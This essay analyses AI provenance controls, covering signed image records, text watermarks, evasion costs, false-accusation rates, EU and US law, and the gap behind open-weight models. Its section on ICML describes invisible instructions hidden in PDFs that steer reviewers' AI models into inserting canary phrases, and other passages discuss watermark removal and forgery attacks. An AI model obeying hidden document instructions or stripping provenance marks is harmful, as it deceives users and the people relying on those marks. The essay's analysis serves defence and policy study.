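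A buyer can often avoid an expensive country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign on those apps needs local numbers. Verifications cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.08 for Meta accounts. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Strict identity rules in one country seem to protect people there mainly when they can see where an account comes from.

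Advertised prices understate the cost of an account that works. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At 26 cents an attempt, with no refunds, a working account costs $1.24 with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second. The better vendors use physical SIM cards, which platforms find harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer's.

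C2PA certificates involve stricter checks and can't be bought at these prices. But if a signing service verified British photographers only by text message, someone could put a false name in a signed record for about ten cents, however strong the cryptography.

### When the record and the watermark disagree

Signed records and watermarks can contradict each other, because checking programs usually look for only one of them. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues gave 500 watermarked AI-made pictures validly signed records that described them as edited by a person and didn't mention AI. The C2PA standard doesn't require signers to disclose AI. A public checking site displayed one of the pictures as human-edited, warning only that the signer was unrecognised, because the researchers had used their own research certificate.

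They propose checking both signals together:

| Signed record | AI watermark | What a viewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not found | Nothing about the origin |
| None | Found | An AI model probably made or edited the picture |
| Discloses AI | Found | The signals agree |
| Doesn't mention AI | Not found | The record is as reliable as its signer |
| Doesn't mention AI | Found | The signals conflict, and somebody should investigate |

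The combined check classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with a conflict. Some of those had gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing. In each of these, the detector still read at least 90% of the watermark's 256 bits correctly, above the 75% it needed.

The perfect score mainly shows that one robust watermark survives mild handling, since comparing the two signals is trivial once the program has read them. The researchers also didn't test any genuine signed photographs, where a false alarm would do the most harm.

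A forger can remove the watermark before signing. The combined check then finds a valid record and no watermark, as it would for a genuine photograph. Nemecek and colleagues consider this outcome arguably more dangerous than the conflict. But the forger now has to remove the watermark as well as forge the record, and a trace detector may still reveal the removal.

Some conflicts will be innocent. A photographer might use an AI tool to remove a speck of dust and then export the picture from a program that records only "edited".

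Other conflicts may be attempts to discredit a genuine picture. Adding an AI watermark to the flood photograph changes its pixels, so the camera's record no longer matches. The attacker can sign the altered version again, but the photographer can respond with the original file and its intact signature, if she kept it. Making real pictures look synthetic is one of the "reversal" attacks that Young and colleagues describe. They recommend that verification sites show where a picture was changed, so viewers can tell a retouched corner of the sky from an invented flood.

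## Detection, penalties and false accusations

When a signed record and a watermark conflict, somebody has to decide whether to accuse the person who posted the picture. How much the prospect of an accusation deters evaders depends on pS, the chance of getting caught (p) times the penalty (S). Even an easily removed mark can make p high if evaders don't know where it is or don't bother to look.

### Instructions hidden in conference papers

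The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried such a mark in 2026. Its reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned AI models, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. If a reviewer strongly preferred Policy B, the organisers did not assign them to Policy A.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked Policy A. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any AI model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a model and pasted its answer into the review form would usually submit a review containing both phrases.

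The check found AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. The organisers deleted those reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person reviewing on behalf of each paper's authors had broken the rule. These rejections also affected any co-authors. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed those 51 people altogether.

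Agarwal and colleagues say that the check wasn't difficult to evade and that people could read about it publicly for almost the entire review period.

Suppose a model saves a reviewer three hours, worth $150, and losing his own paper costs him $5,000. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time. At 80%, a reviewer who pastes the model's answer unedited loses $4,000 on average to save $150. The dollar figures are invented, but a few minutes' care would have been worthwhile. The reviewers who were caught presumably hadn't heard of the check or thought nobody would look.

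This is better evidence of detection than of deterrence. Agarwal and colleagues counted the reviewers they caught, but nobody knows how many others stayed honest because of the check, or how many used a model and edited its answer. The rejections may deter more people next time, although everyone could also learn from the publicity how the check worked. Organisers could respond by moving the mark. A reviewer who has to search ten places for three minutes each would spend half an hour on every paper and still couldn't be sure he had checked everywhere the mark might be.

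Because the mark is in the paper, it can expose a reviewer whose AI model adds no watermark of its own. But it works only while models follow instructions that their users can't see. AI developers have good reason to stop models from doing this, since criminals can hide instructions too.

Some scientists object to using hidden prompts to catch AI peer reviews. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Atito calls the method a "poor mechanism" that leaves the bigger problems of peer review unsolved. But Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers.

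A reviewer may also face consequences elsewhere, since under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* the conference may give the names of people who broke its rules to other conferences and journals that ask. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, allowed reviewers to use AI in 2026 if they disclosed it. This reduces the gain from evasion, because a reviewer can save the same three hours honestly.

### How many accusations are wrong

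ICML could justify a severe penalty because its check was very unlikely to accuse an honest reviewer by chance. The dictionary allows about 14 billion pairs of phrases. An honest review containing 20 of the phrases would contain 190 pairs and have about a one in 76 million chance of including the right one. Even if all of the roughly 80,000 reviews were like that, the chance of any false match would be only about one in a thousand. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest reviews would have flagged about 800 of them, slightly more than the total number ICML caught. The organisers also checked every flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden instruction.

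Statistical watermarks produce far more false alarms. Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays with a detector that flags 59% of AI-written essays and 1% of the others. These rates are the better result that Nemecek and colleagues measured on 400-token passages.

| | 1,000 essays by AI | 100 essays by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 590 | 59 |
| AI essays missed | 410 | 41 |
| Honest essays flagged | 90 | 99 |
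| Share of flags that are wrong | 13% | 63% |

As with the magazine's submissions, most flags are wrong when few of the texts are by AI. In general, the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − b)f / [bt + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of essays written by AI, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. A university that succeeds in discouraging AI-written essays lowers b, so each remaining accusation becomes less reliable.

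If detection scores follow a bell curve, a stricter threshold that lowers the false-positive rate to 0.1% also cuts the true-positive rate from 59% to about 30%. At that threshold, the university flags about 300 AI essays and 9 honest ones in the first case. In the second, it flags about 30 AI essays and 10 honest ones, so a quarter of the accusations are still wrong.

Testing a second essay by the same student can help more. If the 100 students who used AI always do so, and the detector's errors are independent, a second test of the students already flagged will flag about 35 of the 59 guilty ones but only one of the 99 innocent ones. Testing the same essay again would add nothing. Errors also aren't independent if something about a student's honest work causes them, such as frequently quoting watermarked text.

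### How heavily to punish

Honest students also risk punishment, which weakens deterrence. A student who cheats expects to lose tS, and one who doesn't expects to lose fS. Cheating therefore raises a student's expected loss by only (t − f)S.

With the rates above, that is 58% of the penalty. If having a model write the essay saves him $100 worth of time, a penalty of $175 is enough to deter him. Rewriting the essay under supervision might cost him about that much, and it would also give an innocent student a chance to show that she can write. The 90 students wrongly flagged in the first case would lose $15,750 in total. If the university expelled them instead, and expulsion cost each of them $50,000, they would lose $4.5 million.

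Automatic expulsion would be even worse over a whole degree, because a student who honestly writes 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag.

As evasion gets easier, deterrence requires a heavier penalty, and a larger share of the people who face it are innocent. If students learn to disguise their essays so that the detector catches only 10%, the penalty has to rise to about $1,100 to deter the student who would save $100. In the first case, the detector would then flag 100 AI essays and 90 honest ones, so almost half the people facing the heavier penalty would be innocent.

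To check a flagged essay, a university needs evidence beyond the watermark, such as drafts or a conversation about the essay, because readers can't see a statistical pattern as ICML's organisers could see their phrases. Nemecek and colleagues add that a person can dispute a watermark result only through the tools of the company that produced it. They want error rates for the whole population of users and a way to appeal that doesn't depend on the company alone.

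### Writers who used a model only to edit

Some flags correctly identify model use but wrongly implicate the writer, who may have used the model only to edit. How often detectors flag human writing that a model has edited is unknown.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 students wrote their own essays and had a model edit them, and the detector flags 10% of these edited essays. In the second case, with 100 AI-written essays, it flags 59 of the AI-written essays, 200 edited ones and 79 of the rest. AI wrote only 17% of the flagged essays.

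The university could forbid editing with AI as well, as ICML did under Policy A. The 200 flags would then be correct, but the university would be penalizing people for something much less serious. Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI raised a related worry in 2024, when it explained why it hadn't released a text watermark. It said that people writing in a second language rely more on AI help. The existing evidence that detectors treat these writers unfairly comes from style detectors, so it doesn't directly apply to watermarks.

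Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, companies don't have to mark translations, spelling and grammar corrections, or minor polishing. The exemption doesn't cover rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Suppose a scholar writes an essay in Polish and has a model translate it into English. She developed the argument herself, but the model chose nearly every English word. If the provider watermarks everything its model writes, her essay may test positive even though the law required no mark.

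### What European law means by "robust"

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output and make it detectable. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

According to the Commission's guidelines, a robust method still identifies AI content after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks. But a provider doesn't have to use technology that is experimental or not yet on the market, so the more robust sentence watermark that required 22 times as much drafting is probably not compulsory. A provider can't excuse a weak mark by saying it lacks the money, because feasibility doesn't depend on an individual provider's resources. Cost matters when it is out of proportion to a small benefit.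 For example, a car's navigation system can use less robust metadata if its output can't leave the car.

The guidelines also exclude source code, so on the Commission's reading, a company whose watermark is nearly undetectable in code isn't breaking the rule. Nemecek and colleagues had treated code as subject to the same duty as prose.

Independent experts turned these requirements into more detailed commitments in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). They accept that no single technique is usually good enough. Companies that sign the Code must generally put both a signed record and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Very short text is exempt, but text longer than 200 tokens needs a watermark even if detection is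 less reliable.

Signatories must also test their marks against common changes, including compression, cropping, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. Paraphrasing and translation can defeat today's text watermarks, so compliance depends heavily on how "technically feasible" is interpreted. The Code's robustness measure sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own, subject to review by the authorities.

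The Code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, including universities and journalists, because the results can mislead the public. That may prevent some careless accusations, but it may also let a university run a test that the student it accuses can't. Signatories must at least offer a signed copy of each result, which the student could use to show what the university tested and when.

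Signing the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, according to the European Commission's web page introducing it. The underlying duties are mandatory and took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) reports fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. In August, the enforcement bodies were still building up their capacity.

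### Weak encryption that still counted

American copyright law prohibits bypassing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. In 2000, a court had to decide whether the word "effectively" excludes measures that are easy to break.

Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed player's software to work out how DVD encryption operated. Their program, DeCSS, let people copy films from DVDs. When the hacker magazine 2600 posted it, eight film studios sued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (*Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, 2000). The defendants argued that 40-bit encryption was too weak to control access effectively. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer trying a million a second would test them all in less than 13 days.

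Judge Kaplan rejected the argument. Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, people need information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to access the work. DVD encryption met that test whenever nobody was using a program like DeCSS. He added that if the law protected only measures that nobody could get around, it would offer protection "where none is needed" and leave all other measures unprotected.

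The American rule and Article 50(2) therefore both allow imperfect measures. The American rule penalizes the person who defeats a measure, even if the company could have built a better one, while Article 50(2) requires the company to make a reasonable effort to resist attacks.

The American rule probably doesn't protect provenance watermarks. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the rule covers measures that control access to works or prevent infringements such as unauthorised copying, but a watermark doesn't stop anyone from reading or copying an essay. A neighbouring section forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name, to enable or hide infringement. That might cover removing a few signed records, but not most attempts to hide the use of AI.

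### Laws against removing marks

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, forbid people to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels on AI-generated content, or to provide tools or services that help others do so.

The EU's Code applies to evaders mostly through contracts. Signatories promise not to sell or promote tools for defeating marks, and to prohibit customers from intentionally removing signed records, with exceptions for purposes such as research and security audits. For open-source systems, a warning in the documentation is enough. These promises don't bind outsiders like Guillaume Meyer, who built a tool that removes Claude's watermark. Customers who break the terms risk losing their accounts, which is a small penalty if they can open new ones.

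California's AI Transparency Act mainly regulates companies too. It requires makers of large AI systems to mark images, video and audio in a way that is very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. It doesn't cover text. If a maker licenses its system to another company and learns that the company has disabled the marking, it must withdraw the licence. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, so a violation that lasts 30 days costs $150,000.

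The best-documented enforcement against people who supply tools comes from copy protection. In the DVD case, the court ordered 2600 to stop posting DeCSS and linking to other sites that offered it, but by then hundreds of websites claimed to have it. Denuvo's lawsuit against a game cracker also had mixed results. It frightened off another group, but the cracker stayed anonymous.

### Who bears the burden

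Critics think such laws mostly hurt people who weren't trying to cheat. *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good* (Seltzer, 2010) compares CDs, which record companies sold without encryption, with DVDs. Because anyone could lawfully work with the music on a CD, a small company didn't need the music industry's permission to build the Squeezebox, which played music from a home computer through a stereo. Its users wrote and shared their own additions. Makers of DVD players needed a licence that required them to stop owners from modifying the machines, and open-source developers couldn't meet that condition. Films still leaked, often through people inside the industry.

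Exceptions for lawful users may not help much if nobody can legally supply the tools. American officials can exempt certain groups from the ban on getting around access controls, but under the *Copyright Law of the United States* such an exemption is no defence for someone who supplies the tools, such as a program that unlocks a work.

A broad ban on tools that remove provenance marks could obstruct legitimate uses. Researchers needed working removal tools to measure how often watermarks survive, and others need copies of those tools to check the results. A photographer may also want to delete a signed record because it shows where she took a picture of a protest. The ban wouldn't affect evaders who use a model that doesn't mark its output, because they have no mark to remove.

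However, the comparison with DVDs overstates the harm to ordinary users. DVD encryption stopped customers from using films they had bought, while users can still read, copy and edit watermarked text. A ban on selling removal tools might also deter the copywriter, who would never build one himself. The case for a ban is strongest against commercial sellers and weakest against researchers who publish their code.

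Lawmakers can also punish the deception itself. Barnes & Thornburg describes an American rule against fake reviews, including AI-generated reviews from people who don't exist, with penalties of up to roughly $50,000 per violation. If a fake review earns $2, even a one-in-25,000 chance of the maximum penalty cancels the expected gain. A company that posts fake reviews is liable whether or not the text carried a watermark. A photographer who deletes the location data from her photos has done nothing wrong.

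## Unmarked models and falling prices

A company that writes its fake reviews with an unmarked model has no watermark to remove. The option of switching models limits how much any mark can cost an evader. If an article is worth $100 to a copywriter when the best marked model writes it, and $97 when the best unmarked model does, he will never pay more than $3 to remove the mark. If removal would cost more than that, even because it takes a week of work, he will switch models and lose only $3.

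Switching can have costs of its own, so the full limit is

evasion cost ≤ (M − U) + s

where M is what the marked model's work is worth to the evader, U is what the best unmarked model's work is worth, and s is the extra cost of using the unmarked model, including setup and the risk that somebody recognises its style. In the earlier table of the copywriter's options, the quality gap was $8 and s was $7, so no watermark could have cost him more than $15. If the unmarked model is cheaper to run, s can even be negative.

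Researchers who test watermarks sometimes assume that the attacker has no unmarked model as good as the provider's. Diaa and colleagues gave their attacker only weaker models, because someone with an equally good one could write the text without a watermark in the first place. Their finding that a better watermark stopped two-thirds of the previously successful attacks therefore matters only for evaders who still gain something by using the provider's model instead of a weaker, unmarked one.

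The ceiling applies to marks that reveal the use of AI. It doesn't apply to a camera's signed record, which a liar has to forge whichever image generator he uses. It also doesn't apply to people who can't choose their model, such as an employee whose company allows only one, or somebody who forwards a text without knowing Claude wrote it.

### How far behind the unmarked models are

If the large AI companies all mark their text, the best unmarked model will usually be an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index that combines many tests.

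On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and by this measure the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

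Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index to estimate an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and separates benchmarks with public questions from those with secret ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers computer security.

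| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
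| Barry | Computer security | 6–7 months |

Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, which may be why open-weight models look better on public benchmarks. An evader's own task resembles a private question because no developer prepared for it, so the estimate of eight to ten months may be more accurate for unusual work.

The individual scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week, at 159.4. But their plausible ranges overlap, running from 148 to 159 for Kimi and from 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

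### Tasks where the gap still matters

None of these estimates is in dollars. The dollar value of a four-month lag can be large or zero, depending on when marked models first became good enough for the job. If marked models could write an acceptable product review three years ago, open-weight models have been able to do so for more than two years, and M − U is close to zero.

School essays and routine marketing copy probably belong in the same group. Students were already handing in essays written by GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI scores the first version of GPT-4 at 126, more than 25 points below the open-weight Kimi K2.6, so a student who was satisfied with GPT-4 then gives up nothing by using an open-weight model today. The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was only 8 points, though a fussier customer might still notice a difference in style, which these indexes don't measure.

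The gap matters more on long and difficult projects. According to Mozilla, open-weight and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models can manage tasks of eight to twelve hours. Even then, Mozilla's figures have Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding only half the time on twelve-hour tasks. Open-weight models have the same success rate on tasks of about seven hours, and they reach twelve hours about four months later.

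Mozilla also estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but that seems risky to count on. The AI newsletter Interconnects expects closed models to keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open-weight models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will increasingly take over repetitive work. That would include mass-producing reviews and comments.

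Much of the long and difficult work is programming, but a text watermark is barely detectable in code, and the European Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking. A programmer who passes off a model's work as his own might lose hundreds of dollars by switching to a weaker, unmarked model, but he has little reason to switch because the better model's watermark is unlikely to expose him. Watermarks work best on long, open-ended prose, where the unmarked alternative is probably nearly as good.

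A few kinds of writing may fall in between. For example, a consultant's 80-page market analysis needs a model that can keep track of a lot of material, and it is long enough to carry a strong watermark. If the best marked model's version would earn the consultant $5,000 and the best unmarked model's version $4,000, he would spend at most $1,000 to remove the watermark, and making it harder to remove could still deter him. In four to ten months, an open-weight model will probably be able to write the $5,000 version. A closed model may by then write one worth $6,000, but the difference will matter only to clients who want the better report.

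### Whether a mark can survive download

Gemini and Claude's text watermarks are added by the software that picks each word, which the provider runs. Anyone who downloads a model runs that software themselves and can leave the watermark out. Nemecek and colleagues could switch a watermark on and off in Gemma and Llama, and an evader can do the same. Google watermarks Gemini's text but also releases Gemma, which people can run without a watermark.

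To make a mark survive download, the developer has to put it into the model's parameters. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper about why AI companies had been slow to adopt watermarks, describes two ways to do this. The developer can train the model to give a fixed, odd answer to a secret phrase, or to show a subtle pattern of preferences over many questions. Both let a developer prove that somebody has renamed and resold its model. They don't help a teacher tell whether a student used the model to write an essay, because the student won't enter the secret phrase.

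Marks in the parameters also have to survive what people ordinarily do to downloaded models, such as training them further, compressing them to run on smaller machines and cutting out parts that seem unnecessary. These changes can erase a mark even when no one is trying to remove it.

A text watermark can spread to other models without the developer's help. If somebody trains a new model on watermarked text, traces of the watermark can appear in that model's output. Liu and colleagues see this as a way for companies to catch competitors who copy their models. Some open-weight models might also carry a faint version of another company's mark. That would make substitution slightly harder, but it would also make the evidence less reliable, because a test for Claude's watermark could flag text that Claude never wrote.

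Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so most users have to rent it from a company with suitable servers. That company controls the software that samples the words, so it could add a watermark. Evaders would then have only smaller models or hosts that don't add one. Watermarking by hosts is probably more promising than putting a mark in the parameters, but it depends on hosts in many countries doing it.

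### Which costs fall with the price of AI

Removing a watermark by having another model reword the text takes computing, and computing of this kind is quickly getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

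The cost of matching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models have long been able to reword essays, so the slower rate is probably the better guide to the cost of rewording. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis. A reader of the shorter article objected that AI companies have been selling at a loss. If so, part of the fall comes from a subsidy that could end.

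However, the exact rate at which computing prices fall makes little difference to an evader. Suppose treating one article costs $1 for computing and $4 for six minutes of checking at $40 an hour. If computing becomes 13 times cheaper in a year and the cost of checking stays the same, the total falls from $5 to $4.08.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing falls 13-fold a year | $5.00 | $4.08 | $4.01 |
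| Computing falls 4.7-fold a year | $5.00 | $4.21 | $4.05 |
| Ready-made tool, computing falls 13-fold a year | $2.10 | $0.25 | $0.11 |

In the last row, a tool also does the checking. This uses twice as much computing, $2 worth, but only ten cents' worth of the evader's attention. The fall in prices now matters a great deal because computing is almost the whole cost. A firm that earns $2 from each fake review can't afford to treat them at $4.08 each, but it can at 25 cents.

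The big drop in cost comes when people trust a tool enough to stop checking its work. In some tests, models trained to remove watermarks succeed far more often than general-purpose ones. But an evader also needs to know that a given text has lost its watermark and kept its intended meaning. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article made a similar point about AI in business, where companies pay for retries and for a person to approve the result. He expected that cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

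The other terms of the cost formula respond in different ways:

| Cost | Effect of cheaper and better AI |
|---|---|
| F, building a removal tool | Falls, because models help write the software |
| w, work per item | The computing part falls; the attention part falls only if the evader trusts a tool |
| q, quality loss | Falls as rewording models improve, and can't exceed the substitution ceiling for long |
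| d, loss from delay | Falls where the delay was working time, but not where it was a waiting period |
| pS, expected penalty | Doesn't fall by itself, and may rise if checking becomes cheaper |

A new model may well make a CAPTCHA cheaper to solve, but it doesn't make a Japanese SIM card cheaper or get a reluctant bank to approve a merchant account. The price of evading a control should therefore fall less if the control depends on a scarce object, a legal identity or somebody else's decision than if it depends on a task being tedious.

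Defenders benefit from falling prices too. The sturdier sentence watermark that Diaa and colleagues tested required about 22 times as much drafting as its predecessor. If the price of using a model of the same ability falls 13-fold a year, that drafting would cost no more than its predecessor's did after a little over 14 months. A platform could also afford to check every post instead of a sample. The substitution ceiling still limits a sturdier watermark, but wider checking can avoid that limit because a platform can also look for copied accounts and repeated reviews.

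### When effort was the signal

People judged each other by the effort they put into writing long before anyone watermarked text. An employer who reads a carefully tailored cover letter learns that the applicant was willing to spend an evening on it. This signal requires no key or detector, but it works only because writing the letter takes time.

Suppose a tailored letter takes $10 worth of time and the job is worth $200 to whoever gets it. A strong applicant with a 10% chance of being hired can expect $20 from applying, so she writes the letter. A weak applicant with a 3% chance can expect only $6 and doesn't bother. The employer can then reasonably prefer applicants who wrote a letter. If a model writes the letter for ten cents, both apply, and their letters look much the same.

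Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before such models became widely available, but not afterwards.

To estimate how this affected hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and simulated the extreme case in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are not counts of actual hires, so the change in what employers would pay for is more direct evidence.

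Most applicants in this study weren't evading anything, since nobody had forbidden them to use a model. But a provenance control that relies on tedium likewise sorts people only while the task is laborious. When the task becomes easier, the control stops sorting them, even though nobody has broken it.

A watermark probably couldn't restore the cover letter's old value. A 200-word letter gives a detector little text to examine, open-weight models can write good letters without a watermark, and an honest applicant's letter may carry one because she used Claude to correct her English. An employer would do better to ask for something that still takes the applicant time, such as a ten-minute conversation about the job. That also takes ten minutes of the employer's time, so he can't ask every applicant.

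### What providers and users get out of marking

A watermark mainly benefits people who aren't paying for the AI model. Liu and colleagues argue that this, more than any technical weakness, is why providers had been reluctant to use watermarks. Marking text helps teachers and editors, who may not be customers, but it annoys some customers, who can leave if competitors don't mark their text.

OpenAI faced this choice early on, when it built a text watermark but didn't release it. Besides the burden on people writing in a second language, its reasons in 2024 included how easily such marks can be removed and how many false accusations even a low error rate would produce at its scale, according to Nemecek and colleagues. An error rate of one in 1,000 would produce a million false flags across a billion checked texts. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that almost 30% of ChatGPT users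 in a company survey said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't.

Two years later, Anthropic's new watermark provided a rough test of that fear. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* summarises reporting by Business Insider, which found dozens of people on X saying they had cancelled. Business Insider spoke to four of them, including one who had been paying at least $100 a month. But Anthropic said it had seen no overall increase in cancellations since announcing the watermark.

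That is the company's own account of the first few days, and annual subscribers may leave later. Still, it is far below 30%. People often say in surveys that they will do something and then don't. OpenAI's survey question also assumed an unmarked rival of similar quality, but by August 2026 the law was pushing Anthropic's main rivals toward marking too.

The customers who did leave weren't obviously evaders. Komersant's *Paying users are abandoning Anthropic Claude due to the appearance of “watermarks”* describes one who moved to Cursor and Grok because he worried that Claude would mark a CV, or original text he had only asked it to translate. Another used Claude to review code and feared that a mark in files sent to clients would raise doubts about authorship and lead to contractual penalties. He chose Chinese providers. Both accepted the inconvenience of switching to avoid being wrongly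 suspected of hiding something.

Interest in removal was broader. Stanciuc reports that American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60% in a week. By 13 August, over 4,500 GitHub users had starred Guillaume Meyer's tool. According to SC Media, Meyer admitted that day that the part that rewrites text didn't work yet, so the tool could not have removed Claude's mark.

Stars are free, so they are weak evidence of what people would pay or how many would have used the tool on a text that mattered. Some of the interest was probably protest. Meyer said he supported attributing content but objected to this technique because it "treats authorship as a binary thing". SC Media warned that the rush to download the untested tool created a security risk, because the software was unfamiliar and people had no way to check its main claim.

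Liu and colleagues prefer marks in settings where whoever controls the mark also benefits from it. An AI company can use a watermark to keep its own output out of later models' training data. The company can keep the detector private, and it hardly matters if some users rewrite their text, because rewritten text is less harmful as training material. A university can have a model mark each summary of a confidential document so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. The hidden instructions that ICML put in its papers follow the same principle, because the conference that wanted the mark also added it.

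Liu and colleagues' favourite precedent is Apple's iTunes store, which from 2003 sold songs with copy protection and put the buyer's name or account details in each file. Apple began dropping the protection in 2007 and had removed it from the whole catalogue by 2009, but it kept putting the buyer's details in the files. Anyone with the right program could read them, but they mattered only to someone who put the file on the internet. Liu and colleagues suggest that customers put up with the mark because the songs were cheap and easy to buy.

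The comparison makes AI watermarks look somewhat better than they are. Honest iTunes customers had no reason to worry about their names being in their files, but honest Claude customers may worry that an employer will misread the mark. The mark in a song also identified the person who leaked it. According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark carries no identifying information. This is better for privacy, but it means the mark can't be used by itself to identify who posted the fake review.

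### If every large provider marks its text

Liu and colleagues doubted in 2025 that regulation would be enough, because laws apply only within borders and people can run open-weight models themselves. At the time, Google was the only large company marking text. By 2 August 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Signing doesn't guarantee that a company's marks work, but regulation has led more companies to commit to marking than their own incentives did.

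A provider's decision to mark its text depends most on whether its rivals do the same. A company with a million subscribers at $20 a month would lose $600,000 a month if it alone marked its text and 3% of them left for an equally good unmarked rival. If all its close rivals marked theirs too, those people could switch only to a weaker model. Perhaps 0.5% of subscribers would still leave, costing the company $100,000 a month. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company might resist marking alone and accept a rule that binds everyone.

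Marking by all the leading companies also raises the substitution ceiling. While only some of them mark their text, an evader can switch from Claude to an unmarked model that is just as good, so M − U is zero for every task. Once they all do, he has to use an open-weight model or a provider that ignores the rules, and he gives up several months of AI progress. The ceiling then rises from zero to $1,000 for the consultant with the market analysis but stays near zero for the firm with the fake reviews.

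People who left Claude in August may also have avoided marking for only a short time. Since the EU's transition period ended on 2 December, every provider that serves European customers has had the same duty to mark. Chinese providers have labelling rules at home, but they may treat text for foreign customers differently.

However, more marks mean more tests. Each company has its own key, so a teacher who wants to know whether any of five leading models wrote an essay needs five detectors. As with the trace detectors for pictures, false alarms add up. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, together they can flag almost 5%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, and would miss more marked essays. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to make their detectors work together. That could let the teacher submit the essay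 once instead of five times, but it wouldn't remove the extra false alarms unless the companies also agreed on stricter thresholds.

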